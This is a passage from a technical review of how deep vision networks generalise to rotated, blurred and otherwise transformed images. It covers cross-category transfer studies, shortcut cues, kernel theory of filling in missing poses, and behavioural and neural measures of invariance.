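In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to computer-generated objects and found much better transfer for some rotations. In one experiment, a network learned to tell 50 model aeroplanes apart, with each aeroplane as its own category. The network saw between 10 and 40 of them from every direction and the rest only in a limited range of orientations. The training set always contained 200,000 images.

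As the number of fully seen aeroplanes grew, the networks became better at recognising the remaining aeroplanes in orientations they had never seen them in. Accuracy improved mainly for orientations that look like a familiar view rotated in the plane of the picture, as in the FaceScrub experiment, and much less for those that exposed a very different side of the aeroplane. Accuracy also rose when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were figures made of joined blocks. The pattern appeared in four types of network, including a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and can relate distant ones directly.

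So poor transfer of rotation isn't a general property of deep networks. The results may differ because Cooper and colleagues showed even the partially seen objects in a range of orientations, including a full turn about one axis, while the FaceScrub people who weren't shown transformed in training appeared only in ordinary photographs. The rendered objects were also centred and evenly lit. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

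Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that invariance transferred poorly between classes for rotation, background brightness and stroke thickness, none of which changes the arrangement of a character's parts. They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and gave the characters very unequal numbers of training images, from 4,828 for the most common to 5 for the rarest. They made a separate version of the dataset for each change, and in the rotation version they rotated every image by a random amount.

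This design varies how many transformed examples each category has, rather than dividing the categories into two groups. If robustness carried over easily between categories, the network should handle rotation almost as well for a rare character as for a common one, since it has seen thousands of rotated characters overall. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the network's output probabilities changed when they transformed a test image again. For all three kinds of transformation, the probabilities changed more for rarer characters. Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

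Rare characters have fewer original images than common ones, as well as fewer transformed versions. To separate the two effects, the researchers made datasets in which every character had the same number of originals and only the number of transformed versions varied. The same trend appeared, so the variety of transformations seen for a character seems to be the main cause. Zhou and colleagues use "invariance" to mean that the network's output stays the same when the image is transformed, so a network that gave the same wrong answer with the same confidence every time would get a perfect score. They did not measure invariance in the network's internal activity.

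### When the transformation gives away the category

Within-category accuracy was close to 100 per cent when only a handful of categories appeared transformed. As that number grew, it fell to the level of a network trained with every category transformed, while across-category accuracy rose.

A network does best on blurred faces when it has trained on the fewest of them, because the blur itself can help identify the person. If only one person appears blurred in training, the network can label every blurred image as that person without using the face at all. With 10 seen-transformed people, a network that detected only the blur and guessed among the 10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. To do better, it would have to tell the 10 faces apart, but this is much easier than choosing among 388. With all 388 people seen transformed, the blur gives no information about who is in the picture.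 The fall in within-category accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the network is getting worse at recognizing blurred faces, since the task gets harder as more people are seen transformed.

If this explanation is right, a network that has learned to associate blur with a few people should give their names to blurred photographs of everyone else. The team checked this with confusion matrices, which are tables of how often a classifier assigns images from one group to another. For each transformation and each number of seen-transformed categories, they counted how many transformed images from each group were assigned a category in the same group and how many were assigned one in the other group.

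The networks mostly mistook transformed images of unseen-transformed people for seen-transformed people. With 10 seen-transformed people, fewer than 3 in 100 mistakes would fall on them if the mistakes were spread evenly over all the wrong names. The networks were therefore using the transformation as a feature of the category, much as they might use a beard or a hairstyle.

The cue also makes the across-category results harder to interpret. A network may fail on a blurred face because its neurons no longer respond to the blurred features. Or the neurons may respond well enough to identify the person, but the blur raises the scores of the seen-transformed people even higher. Suppose the features in a blurred photograph give the right person a score of 5 and everyone else a score of 1. If the blur adds 6 to the score of each seen-transformed person, they all reach 7 and the network picks one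 of them. By the two-line proof, a network invariant to blur at some layer couldn't make this mistake. But low across-category accuracy doesn't show how much the network could have recognised without the misleading cue.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tried to estimate the effect of such a cue using changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on photographs of all the categories and sketches of only some, then tested them on sketches of the others. This is the same split between categories, although a sketch of a dog isn't a transformed copy of a particular photograph.

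A model trained almost entirely on photographs named 19.5 per cent of these sketches correctly. Adding sketches of other categories to the training set did not improve accuracy, which was 19.2 per cent. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned that every sketch belongs to one of the categories it had seen sketched, so they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers in the test. The model could then no longer choose those things by mistake, and accuracy rose to 27.1 per cent. When the training set also included other styles, such as paintings and clip art, the same replacement raised accuracy from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent.

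The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may explain some of the gain. Still, the size of the gain suggests that a misleading cue can hide a good deal of robustness. The gain closed only part of the gap to a model that had also trained on sketches of the tested categories, which reached 44.3 per cent.

The cue may not account for every failure. The same researchers tested very simple line drawings from a collection called Quickdraw. One model recognised 50.7 per cent of the drawings from categories it had seen drawn this way, but only 1.7 per cent of those from other categories, although it had seen those categories in several other styles. Some training captions mentioned the picture's style, and the researchers wondered whether this had led the model to treat the drawings as a separate kind of thing. When they removed every mention of style, accuracy on the other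 categories fell further, to 0.7 per cent.

In the face and ImageNet experiments, the cue weakens as more categories appear transformed. Across-category accuracy could therefore have risen partly because the network relied less on the cue and partly because it recognised the transformed features better. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributed. Zaidi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that invariant representations may have emerged, but say they cannot confirm this without analysing the neural activity.

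## What can behavioural tests show about invariance, and what can they not?

A behavioural test compares a network's outputs for original and transformed images without looking at its neurons. Failing the test can disprove exact invariance, but passing it has several possible explanations. The network may be invariant, it may be interpolating between poses it has already seen, or it may be adding separate contributions from the object and the transformation.

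### What a failure rules out

The two-line proof shows that exact invariance at any layer keeps the network's answer the same. So if a network gives a sharp photograph and its blurred version different names, its activity for the two must differ at every layer, even if both names are wrong.

If a test reports only accuracy, the score on transformed images has to be compared with the score on the untransformed ones. Suppose a network correctly names the person in 90 per cent of a set of sharp photographs, but in only 30 per cent of the blurred versions. Blurring must have changed the answer from right to wrong for at least 60 per cent of the photographs, so exact invariance fails for those. If the network had named only 30 per cent of the sharp photographs correctly, the same score on the blurred ones would not show whether invariance held, because every answer might have stayed the same.

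A changed label after an image is transformed doesn't show how far the network's internal activity moved, because a tiny change in activity can flip the label when the margin is small. It also doesn't show anything about images of other categories.

### From unseen-transformed to seen-transformed categories

Networks trained with only a few seen-transformed categories failed on transformed images of the other categories. From this, Jang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the networks' robustness for the seen-transformed categories "can not be driven by invariance".

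But the failure occurred on different categories from the ones the conclusion is about. A network could have one neuron for category A, which outputs 1 for both upright and rotated A, and one for category C, which outputs 1 for upright C and 0 for rotated C. This network fails on rotated C, yet it recognises rotated A because A's neuron is invariant. To rule out such cases, the inference needs the further premise that a network invariant to a transformation for some categories is also invariant to it for the others.

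In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pasted cut-out photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained a separate ResNet-18 on each of 18 kinds of transformation, including rotation, blur and noise. They then took pairs of images that differed only in how the object was transformed, and measured the distance between the penultimate-layer activity for each image. They divided this by the average distance between any two images to get a sensitivity score. A score of 0 means exact invariance, and a score near 1 means that transforming the object changes the activity about as much as picking another image at random.

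| Test images | Networks trained on the transformation | Networks trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from the training set | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects of the same general kind, but much less to random patterns and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on random patterns did worse, scoring 0.12 on the patterns from their training set and 0.44 on new ones. So the premise is reasonable for categories that resemble each other, such as faces, but doubtful for very different ones.

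Even for faces, there are two reasons for caution. First, every training object in this experiment appeared transformed, whereas Jang and colleagues draw their conclusion from networks that saw only a few categories transformed, which may be too few for shared invariance to develop. Second, Jang and colleagues measured nearly identical invariance in the neurons for the two groups of categories, except when few categories appeared transformed, which is the case in dispute. Kempf and colleagues also found that their CLIP models could handle new combinations of category and style only if they had learned shared representations in their intermediate layers. It therefore seems that a network may or may not learn such sharing.

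The conclusion about the seen-transformed categories may still be right, and it can be supported without the premise. When only a few people appear blurred in training, the blur helps to identify them, so registering it is useful for the task. Speicher and colleagues showed how strongly such usefulness affects a network's sensitivity by pasting small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained to classify the photographs became almost insensitive to the pasted objects, with a score of 0.08, while one trained to name the objects scored 0.99.

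A simple behavioural check on particular images could disprove exact invariance for the seen-transformed category, with no assumption about other categories. If a network gives a seen-transformed person a higher score when the photograph is blurred than when it is sharp, its activity must differ between the two versions.

### How a network can fill in a missing pose

Success is harder to interpret, because a network can recognise an object in a pose it has never seen that object in without having learned anything general about rotation. Perin and Deny (2024) explain in detail how this can happen in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. In their set-up, most classes appear in training at every rotation, but one class lacks a pose, and they test whether the network recognises that class in the missing pose.

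Their theory covers networks with extremely wide layers. As the width grows without limit, training changes the inner weights so little that the network behaves like a kernel machine. A kernel is a formula that gives a similarity score for any two images. To predict a label for a new image, the machine takes a weighted sum of the similarity scores between that image and the training images. Training sets the weights in this sum, but the kernel depends only on the network's design. If the kernel gives an upright digit and a rotated one a low similarity score before training, it still does so afterwards.

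The simplest version has two classes, A (labelled +1) and B (labelled −1), each in N poses. The 2N images form a ring in which the classes alternate: A in the first pose, B in the first pose, A in the second pose, and so on. The similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are on the ring. The training set contains every image except A in the first pose.

Let K be the table of similarities and s the list of correct labels, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Let e be a list with a 1 for the missing image and 0 everywhere else. If the prediction for the missing image is 1 − ε, the full list of labels is y = s − εe, and ε is the error. Kernel regression chooses the prediction that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible, a quantity that is large when similar images have very different labels. Expanding it gives

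yᵀK⁻¹y = sᵀK⁻¹s − 2ε eᵀK⁻¹s + ε² eᵀK⁻¹e,

which is smallest when

ε = eᵀK⁻¹s / eᵀK⁻¹e.

The symmetry of the ring simplifies both parts of this fraction. An eigenvector of K is a pattern that K only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. On a ring, these patterns are waves of different frequencies. The alternating labels are the wave with the highest frequency, so Ks = λ_N s, where λ_N is that wave's eigenvalue. Then K⁻¹s = s/λ_N, so the numerator is 1/λ_N.

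The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹. All of these entries are equal because every position on the ring is equivalent. Their sum is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, so each entry is the mean inverse eigenvalue, written ⟨λ⁻¹⟩. The error is therefore

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

If ε is below 1, the prediction is positive and the network correctly chooses A. If ε is above 1, it chooses B.

With two poses per class there are only four images, so we can calculate the eigenvalues by hand. Let a be an image's similarity to itself, b its similarity to each image of the other class, and c its similarity to the other image of its own class. In order of frequency, the eigenvalues are a + 2b + c, a − c, a − 2b + c and a − c. The third belongs to the alternating pattern.

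| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself (a) | 1.625 | 2 |
| Similarity to the other class (b) | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to its own class in the other pose (c) | 0.625 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 4, 1, 0.5, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 1 |
| Inverse eigenvalue of the alternating pattern | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean inverse eigenvalue | 1.0625 | 0.6875 |
| Error | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Prediction | −0.88, wrong | 0.27, right |

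In case 1, the missing image is more similar to the other class than to its own class in the other pose, and the network misclassifies it. In case 2, it is more similar to its own class, and the network classifies it correctly. Seeing B in every pose doesn't teach the network in either case that turning an object leaves its class unchanged. The images of B affect the result only through their similarity to the missing image.

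Perin and Deny identify two things that reduce the error. Separating the classes further raises the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern. Adding more poses puts the missing pose closer to its neighbours. Many of the other eigenvalues then become very small, so the mean inverse eigenvalue grows and the error shrinks.

The formula also covers networks with invariance built in, such as convolutional networks that average their final activity over all positions. In these networks, the kernel has the same values for an image and a shifted copy of it. Some eigenvalues are then zero, the mean inverse eigenvalue becomes infinite and the error is exactly 0. But accuracy depends only on whether the error is above or below 1, so a network with an error of 0.73 scores the same as one that is exactly invariant.

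Networks that average over positions also had very low errors on rotated digits, although this averaging doesn't make them invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that these networks detect local details that rotated versions of a digit share.

### The test on rotated digits

Perin and Deny also trained ordinary networks of finite width on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They rotated every image to several evenly spaced angles and left the upright images of one digit out of the training set. They repeated this for each of the ten digits with a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

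With eight angles, all three did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training images, but considerably worse on the upright pose, which was missing from training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data, instead of the usual 20, didn't help. Some of the failures were probably unavoidable, because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6, but the results are averaged over all ten digits.

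Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually as the number of angles increased, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. If the networks had at some point learned that rotation never changes a digit's identity, we might expect a sudden jump instead. For a small perceptron, the theory's predictions and the trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles in much the same way. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their design.

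That conclusion may be too broad. The theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, but in real networks it can change quickly early in training. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks that learn new features may be able to learn symmetries in at least some cases, and that other datasets or deeper networks might give different results. They also had to adjust the similarities between real digits, since these don't form a perfect ring. Still, the theory describes one way a network can succeed without invariance, which is enough to show that successful behaviour doesn't prove invariance.

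Filling in from nearby poses doesn't explain success in the across-category test. In the digit experiment, the network sees the left-out class turned slightly to either side of the missing pose. In the face experiments, the network sees some people only in ordinary photographs, with no partly rotated or slightly blurred versions to fill in from. The very poor transfer for rotation is what we would expect if networks relied on nearby poses, but the much better transfer for blur needs another explanation.

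Cooper and colleagues' aeroplane experiment falls between the two designs, because even the partly seen aeroplanes appeared in a range of orientations. But closely spaced poses don't obviously explain why recognition of these aeroplanes improved as more of the other aeroplanes were shown from every direction.

### Adding up the object and the transformation

A network could also pass the across-category test by treating the object and the transformation as separate parts and adding their effects. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analysed kernel machines on inputs made of several parts. In their models, the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

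For inputs with two parts, they prove that the output for a training example has the form

f = f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(the combination).

The last term lets the model memorise individual combinations. For a combination that wasn't in the training set, this term disappears and the model adds one value for each part. For example, the parts might be a person and the presence or absence of blur. If the training set has only sharp photographs of someone, the model can still respond to a blurred one by adding the value it learned for that person to the value it learned for blur. It can do this without training on half-blurred photographs of that person, and without its features becoming invariant to blur.

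This can go wrong in two ways that resemble failures in the across-category test. The combination term may contribute part of the answer for the sharp photographs, leaving the person's own value too small. The value for blur may also favour the people who appeared blurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the first problem a memorisation leak and the second a shortcut bias, which is the same problem as the misleading cue in the face experiments.

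The theory assumes that the parts are already separate in the input. In a photograph they aren't, so a network would first have to learn to separate a face from its blur. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) show that trained networks can learn something similar. They trained ResNet-50 networks to report two properties of each image, such as shape and colour, and left many combinations of the two out of the training set.

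Accuracy on the missing combinations improved with more shapes, colours and combinations, but not with more images of the same combinations. This suggests that the benefit in the face experiments may have come from the variety of people shown transformed, and not just from the larger number of transformed images. The original design couldn't separate the two.

In the networks with the most varied training data, the activity for an image was close to a sum of two parts, u_shape + u_colour. Uselis and colleagues prove that when the sum is exact, two combinations for each shape and colour are enough for perfect accuracy on the rest. Such a network isn't invariant to colour, because a change from red to blue shifts the activity by the same amount and in the same direction for every shape. A readout for shape can still work perfectly as long as this shift affects every shape's score equally.

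The networks had to report both properties, so they had to keep information about colour. A classifier that only names objects has less need to keep information about blur. The experiment therefore shows that a network can succeed on new combinations even though its activity changes, but it does not show that this happened in the face and ImageNet networks.

### Measures that look beyond the label

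A network's label can stay the same when its output probabilities change. Suppose a network assigns a sharp photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a dog and a 10 per cent probability of showing a wolf, and blurring changes these to 60 and 40 per cent. The label is still "dog", but activity must have changed at every layer for the probabilities to change.

Zhou and colleagues used this extra information when they found that outputs were less stable for rarer Japanese characters. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which for probabilities p before the transformation and q after it is

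D = Σ p log(p/q),

summed over all categories. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the dog example it is 0.23.

The researchers then trained a second model to imitate changes in background brightness and stroke thickness, and used it to make altered copies of the rare characters for training. The classifier's outputs for those characters became more stable, so training on transformed examples of other characters had evidently not been enough to make them as stable as they could be.

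The larger change in output probabilities for rare characters looks like evidence against shared invariance, but we can't tell from the outputs whether the difference arises in the neurons or in the readout. A transformation might change the network's activity by the same small amount for common and rare characters, while a readout trained on only five examples of a rare character turns that change into a larger difference in probability.

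The divergence also depends on how confident the network is. With two categories, if the gap between their scores shrinks from 5 to 4, the divergence is about 0.005. If it shrinks from 1 to 0, the divergence is about 0.11, more than 20 times as large for the same change in the gap. Networks are often less confident about rare classes, which could explain some of the trend.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, avoid the second problem by also comparing the raw scores. Their logit invariance error is half the squared distance between the scores for an image and those for its transformed version. It is stricter than the divergence because a transformation that adds the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but still counts as an error.

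They also computed saliency maps, which show the pixels that influence the answer most. They then turned the maps for different rotations back to a common orientation and measured their similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

One study compared three ways of training small networks to recognise digits in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. The first network had rotation invariance built into its design. The second was an ordinary network trained on rotated digits. The third was like the second, but its training also penalised changes in the scores.

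| Network | Accuracy (per cent) | Logit invariance error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on rotated digits | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Trained with a penalty as well | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate, but the second one's scores change a great deal when a digit is rotated. With nine categories, an error of 98.6 is equivalent to every score changing by about 4.7. The second network also relies on different parts of the digit in different orientations. It is clearly not invariant, but we could not tell this from its accuracy.

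This network's learned stability was also fragile. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, even a small amount of blending made its output probabilities less stable under rotation. The network with built-in invariance and the one trained with the penalty both stayed stable. Testing stability on unfamiliar images can therefore expose a lack of invariance that doesn't show up on images like those in the training set.

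Stable outputs are not always a good sign. Moskalev and colleagues found that the networks trained with the penalty became less sensitive to all kinds of changes in the image, not just rotation, and lost accuracy. A low error is therefore informative only if the network can still tell the categories apart.

### Why finer measures still stop at the output

All of these measures can show that a network's activity changes while the label stays the same, but none can prove that the activity stays the same. This includes saliency maps, which depend only on how the scores respond to changes in the pixels, even though they may seem to reveal the network's inner workings.

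The toy network with two neurons per category, s(1 + t) and s(1 − t), shows why. Its score is 2s whatever the strength t of the transformation. We could replace each pair with a single neuron that outputs 2s without changing the scores for any image. The two networks would have the same accuracy, divergence, logit error and saliency maps, even though only the second has neurons that are invariant to the transformation.

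More test images wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because both give the same output for every possible image. When a network has more categories than neurons in its penultimate layer, unchanged scores can imply unchanged activity in that layer, but only if its readout weights meet the required condition. Checking this requires looking inside the network.

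## How is invariance measured in neural activity?

An exactly invariant network would have the same activity for an image and its transformed version. Real networks are not exactly invariant, and researchers have measured how far they deviate in several ways. Some score individual neurons, some compare the activity of a whole layer, and others search for images that leave the activity unchanged.

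### The invariance coefficient

Jang and colleagues score each neuron separately. They check whether a neuron that detects some feature, such as a dog's nose, keeps responding to it when the image is transformed.

The first step is to divide a neuron's activity by the highest value it reaches on any test image, transformed or not. The result, f(x), lies between 0 and 1 because neurons in these networks never output negative numbers. The raw size of the activity means little, since doubling it and halving the next layer's weights on it leaves the network's answers unchanged.

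Next, they keep only the images that activate the neuron, meaning that f(x) or f(T(x)) exceeds a threshold τ. This excludes cases such as a dog-nose detector that barely responds to a car, whether sharp or blurred, which doesn't help the network name the car.

For each remaining image, they calculate

score = 1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

If the activity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.86. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. A neuron whose activity doesn't change scores 1, and one that responds to only one of the two versions scores 0. A neuron's invariance coefficient is its average score over all the images that activate it.

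The score for an image depends only on the ratio between the two activities. Halving or doubling the activity gives a score of 0.67, a threefold change gives 0.5 and a tenfold change gives 0.18. Dividing by the neuron's maximum therefore doesn't change the score, and only helps decide which images count as active.

Neurons with the same average can behave very differently. A coefficient of 0.5 could mean the activity changes threefold for every image, or it could mean the activity stays the same for half of the images and disappears for the other half. A neuron that gives the same positive output for every image would score 1, although it carries no information about any object. Such neurons seem to be rare in these networks, where a typical neuron is active for 1 to 20 per cent of the images.

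### Choosing the activity threshold

If τ is too low, the coefficient includes images that the neuron hardly responds to, and if it is too high, it leaves out activity that the network's accuracy depends on. Jang and colleagues chose τ by ablation. For each image, they set the activity of every neuron below the threshold to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and took the highest one that reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent, which was 0.1 for FaceScrub and 0.05 for ImageNet.

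With these thresholds, 10 to 20 per cent of the neurons were active for a given image. Switching off the rest lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent overall. Switching off the active neurons left accuracy very low for every transformation, though still above chance, so the inactive neurons probably hold a little redundant information.

This is good evidence that the coefficient covers the neurons that produce the answer, but it doesn't show that their invariance matters, because switching off a neuron removes everything it signals about the object. The same ablation would destroy the accuracy of the four-neuron toy network, in which no active neuron is invariant. Jang and colleagues report these tests only for within-category accuracy, so the threshold may work less well for unseen-transformed categories.

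The coefficient depends on the threshold. Suppose blurring lowers a neuron's activity by 0.1 for each of three images, from 1 to 0.9, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.12 to 0.02. The scores are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.29. With a threshold of 0.1, all three images count and the coefficient is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.2, the last image drops out and the coefficient rises to 0.92. Since FaceScrub and ImageNet have different thresholds, small differences between their coefficients mean little.

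A single unusual image can have a similar effect. If a neuron's ordinary responses are around 4 but one photograph drives it to 50, dividing by the maximum reduces the ordinary responses to about 0.08, and the FaceScrub threshold excludes them.

### The earlier top-1% measure

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, also restricted their measure to images that activate a neuron. They said that a neuron "fires" if its activity exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each neuron so that it fires for 1 per cent of random images. They then took the images that activated the neuron most strongly, altered them by various amounts, and recorded how often the neuron still fired. The neuron's score is

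S = L / G,

where L is the share of altered images for which it fires and G is the share of random images for which it fires. With G at 0.01, a neuron that fires for every altered image scores 100, and one that fires for 32 per cent of them scores 32. Dividing by G stops a neuron that fires for everything from getting a high score.

This measure works even for changes that are hard to produce by computer. Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second and used the five frames before and after an image as its altered versions. This let them test rotation in depth without computing how the rotated object would look. In networks trained without labels, they found that invariance increased with layer depth, modestly in one type of network and substantially in another.

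But this measure records only whether a unit fires, not how strongly. If the threshold is 50, a fall in activation from 100 to 51 counts as no change, while a fall from 51 to 49 counts as a complete loss.

Jang and colleagues object instead that the measure leaves out the other 99 per cent of images. If a neuron is active for 20 per cent of images, a 1 per cent cut-off covers only a twentieth of the images that activate it. They repeated the ablation test with cut-offs from 0.5 to 40 per cent and found that much of the network's accuracy depended on activity that the 1 per cent cut-off excludes. They report that even a 20 per cent cut-off excluded activity that affected accuracy. This last result is surprising because, by their own threshold, few neurons should be active for more than 20 per cent of the images.

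*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* reports another test of the 2009 measure, using networks trained on increasingly varied rotations, shifts or changes of scale. Measured invariance was expected to rise with this variety, but the measure often gave networks trained on transformed images lower scores than those trained without them. The test used an approximate threshold because finding the exact one for every neuron would have taken too much memory, so the original measure might have done better.

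More seriously, the test is valid only if a network that has learned to handle transformed images has become more invariant inside, which is the hypothesis in dispute. If researchers choose a measure because it rises with robustness, they can't use it as independent evidence that robustness comes from invariance.

The same paper proposes an alternative called normalised variance, which compares the effect of transforming an image with the effect of switching to another image. Suppose a neuron has these activities:

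| Image | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 8 |
| Car | 6 | 4 |
| Shoe | 2 | 0 |

The variance between the sharp and blurred versions is 2 for each object. The variance among the three objects is 16, whether they are sharp or blurred. The normalised variance is 2/16 = 0.125. A value of 0 means exact invariance, and 1 means blurring changes the activity as much as switching objects does.

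The neuron is close to invariant by normalised variance, but its invariance coefficient is only 0.56. Normalised variance is low because a drop of 2 is small compared with the neuron's range. The coefficient instead compares the drop with the response to each image, so the dog scores 0.89 but the shoe scores 0. Two studies using different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same neuron without either making a mistake.

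### The specialisation score

A low coefficient shows that a neuron's activity changes, but not whether the neuron prefers transformed or untransformed images. To find out, Jang and colleagues removed the absolute value from the formula:

specialisation = (f(T(x)) − f(x)) / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

A neuron that responds only to the transformed version scores +1, and one that responds only to the untransformed version scores −1. A neuron whose response falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the image is transformed scores −0.78. If a network recognises blurred and sharp dogs with separate groups of neurons, the group for blurred dogs should score near +1 and the group for sharp dogs near −1.

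An average score near 0 is harder to interpret than a single score near 0. A neuron that scores +0.78 for half of its images and −0.78 for the other half averages 0, as does a perfectly invariant neuron. The first neuron's invariance coefficient would be only 0.22, so the average score and the coefficient are best read together.

### Comparing the activity of a whole layer

Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, compare all the neurons in a layer at once. They take the difference between each neuron's activity for an image and for its transformed version, square it, and average over the neurons. Call this d(x, T(x)). Their score is

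σ = 1 − d(x, T(x)) / (average of d between x and the images in the test set).

A σ of 1 means that the original and transformed images produce identical activity, and a σ of 0 means that their activity differs as much as it typically does between two different images. Speicher and colleagues' sensitivity score uses a similar ratio of distances but doesn't square them, and a higher score means less invariance. If the ratio is 0.4 with ordinary distances, it is 0.16 with squared ones, so the same activity would give a sensitivity of 0.4 and a σ of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

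Hernández-García and colleagues applied their score to a network with nine convolutional layers, trained on randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and recoloured CIFAR-10 photographs. The network reached 91.5 per cent accuracy, but none of its layers was more invariant than the raw pixels. When the team added a penalty for differences between transformed versions of the same image, invariance rose with depth in every layer but the last. Accuracy hardly changed, at 92.2 per cent, despite the large difference in invariance.

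Kvinge and colleagues explain why such scores need a comparison with other images. If we multiply all of a layer's activity by 10 and divide the readout weights by 10, the network's output stays the same, but every distance in the layer is 10 times as large. Dividing by the typical distance between the layer's responses to different images removes this effect. It also helps identify networks that seem invariant only because they hardly respond to anything. The output probabilities of an untrained network barely changed when Kvinge and colleagues rotated its images, but the normalised score showed that its internal activity was much less invariant than a trained network's.

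A network can score as more invariant on this comparison only because its activity differs more between images. Suppose rotating an image moves its activity by 2 in each of two networks, and the typical distance between images is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.1, so the second network looks twice as invariant, although rotation moves the activity by the same amount in both.

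Kvinge and colleagues may have seen this happen when they compared ordinary networks trained on rotated digits with networks designed to handle rotation. The specially designed networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance, but the ordinary networks were more invariant by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two activity vectors and ignores their length. When the comparison to other images was left out, the specially designed networks were more invariant by cosine similarity too. The ordinary networks had apparently become better at separating different digits rather than at keeping rotated copies of a digit together.

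### Fitting a map from one set of activity to the other

A low score on any of these measures leaves open whether the activity changed haphazardly or in a regular way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, separate the two by looking for a formula that predicts the activity for a transformed image from the activity for the original:

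h(T(x)) ≈ A h(x) + b.

A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and both must be the same for every image. The layer is equivariant if the formula works for some such A and b, and invariant if it works when A leaves every number unchanged and b is all zeros.

In the four-neuron toy network, turning an object upside down swaps a1 with a2 and b1 with b2. A single table, A, describes this swap exactly, so the network is equivariant but not invariant.

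The test is informative only if the formula is simple. If a layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, some function will always predict the transformed activity by reconstructing the image, transforming it and running the network again.

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted their formulas in two ways. The first minimised the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The second used the formula to undo the transformation inside the network, passed the corrected activity to the remaining layers, and minimised classification errors. In AlexNet, flipping ImageNet photographs upside down raised the error rate from 43 to 75 per cent, and the corrections removed most of that increase, or all of it in some layers.

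From the third convolutional layer onwards, minimising classification errors gave much better accuracy than the other method, even though that method produced activity closer to the target. This weakens the case for measuring invariance with any score based on distance alone.

The two researchers also counted how many of AlexNet's pattern detectors were invariant. Each detector in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activity, and flipping the image flips the grid too. They first moved the activity back into place, so a detector counted as invariant if it responded the same way at the corresponding position. This is looser than the strict condition h(T(x)) = h(x). They then left as many detectors as possible without further correction, as long as performance worsened by no more than 5 per cent.

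| Convolutional layer | Left-right flip (% invariant) | Upside-down flip (% invariant) | Quarter-turn (% invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 55 | 44 |
| 2 | 51 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 62 | 34 | 31 |
| 4 | 89 | 32 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 18 | 22 |

Objects facing left and right are both common in training photographs, and by the fifth layer nearly every detector was invariant to a left-right flip. Few training photographs are upside down or on their side, and invariance to those changes was highest in the first layer. These figures show that partial invariance, unlike exact invariance, can disappear in later layers. How invariant a network appears therefore depends on which layer researchers measure.

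### Searching for images that leave the activity unchanged

All of these methods start with a chosen transformation. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues start with the activity instead in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They record a network's activity for a photograph at one layer, then adjust the pixels of a random noise image step by step until it produces nearly the same activity at that layer. The resulting image is called a model metamer, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

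An imperfect match could be a coincidence, so the team accepted a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and three measures of similarity between the activity the two images produced were far higher than for random pairs of images. When the match is good at one layer, it is also good at every later layer, but activity in earlier layers can differ considerably.

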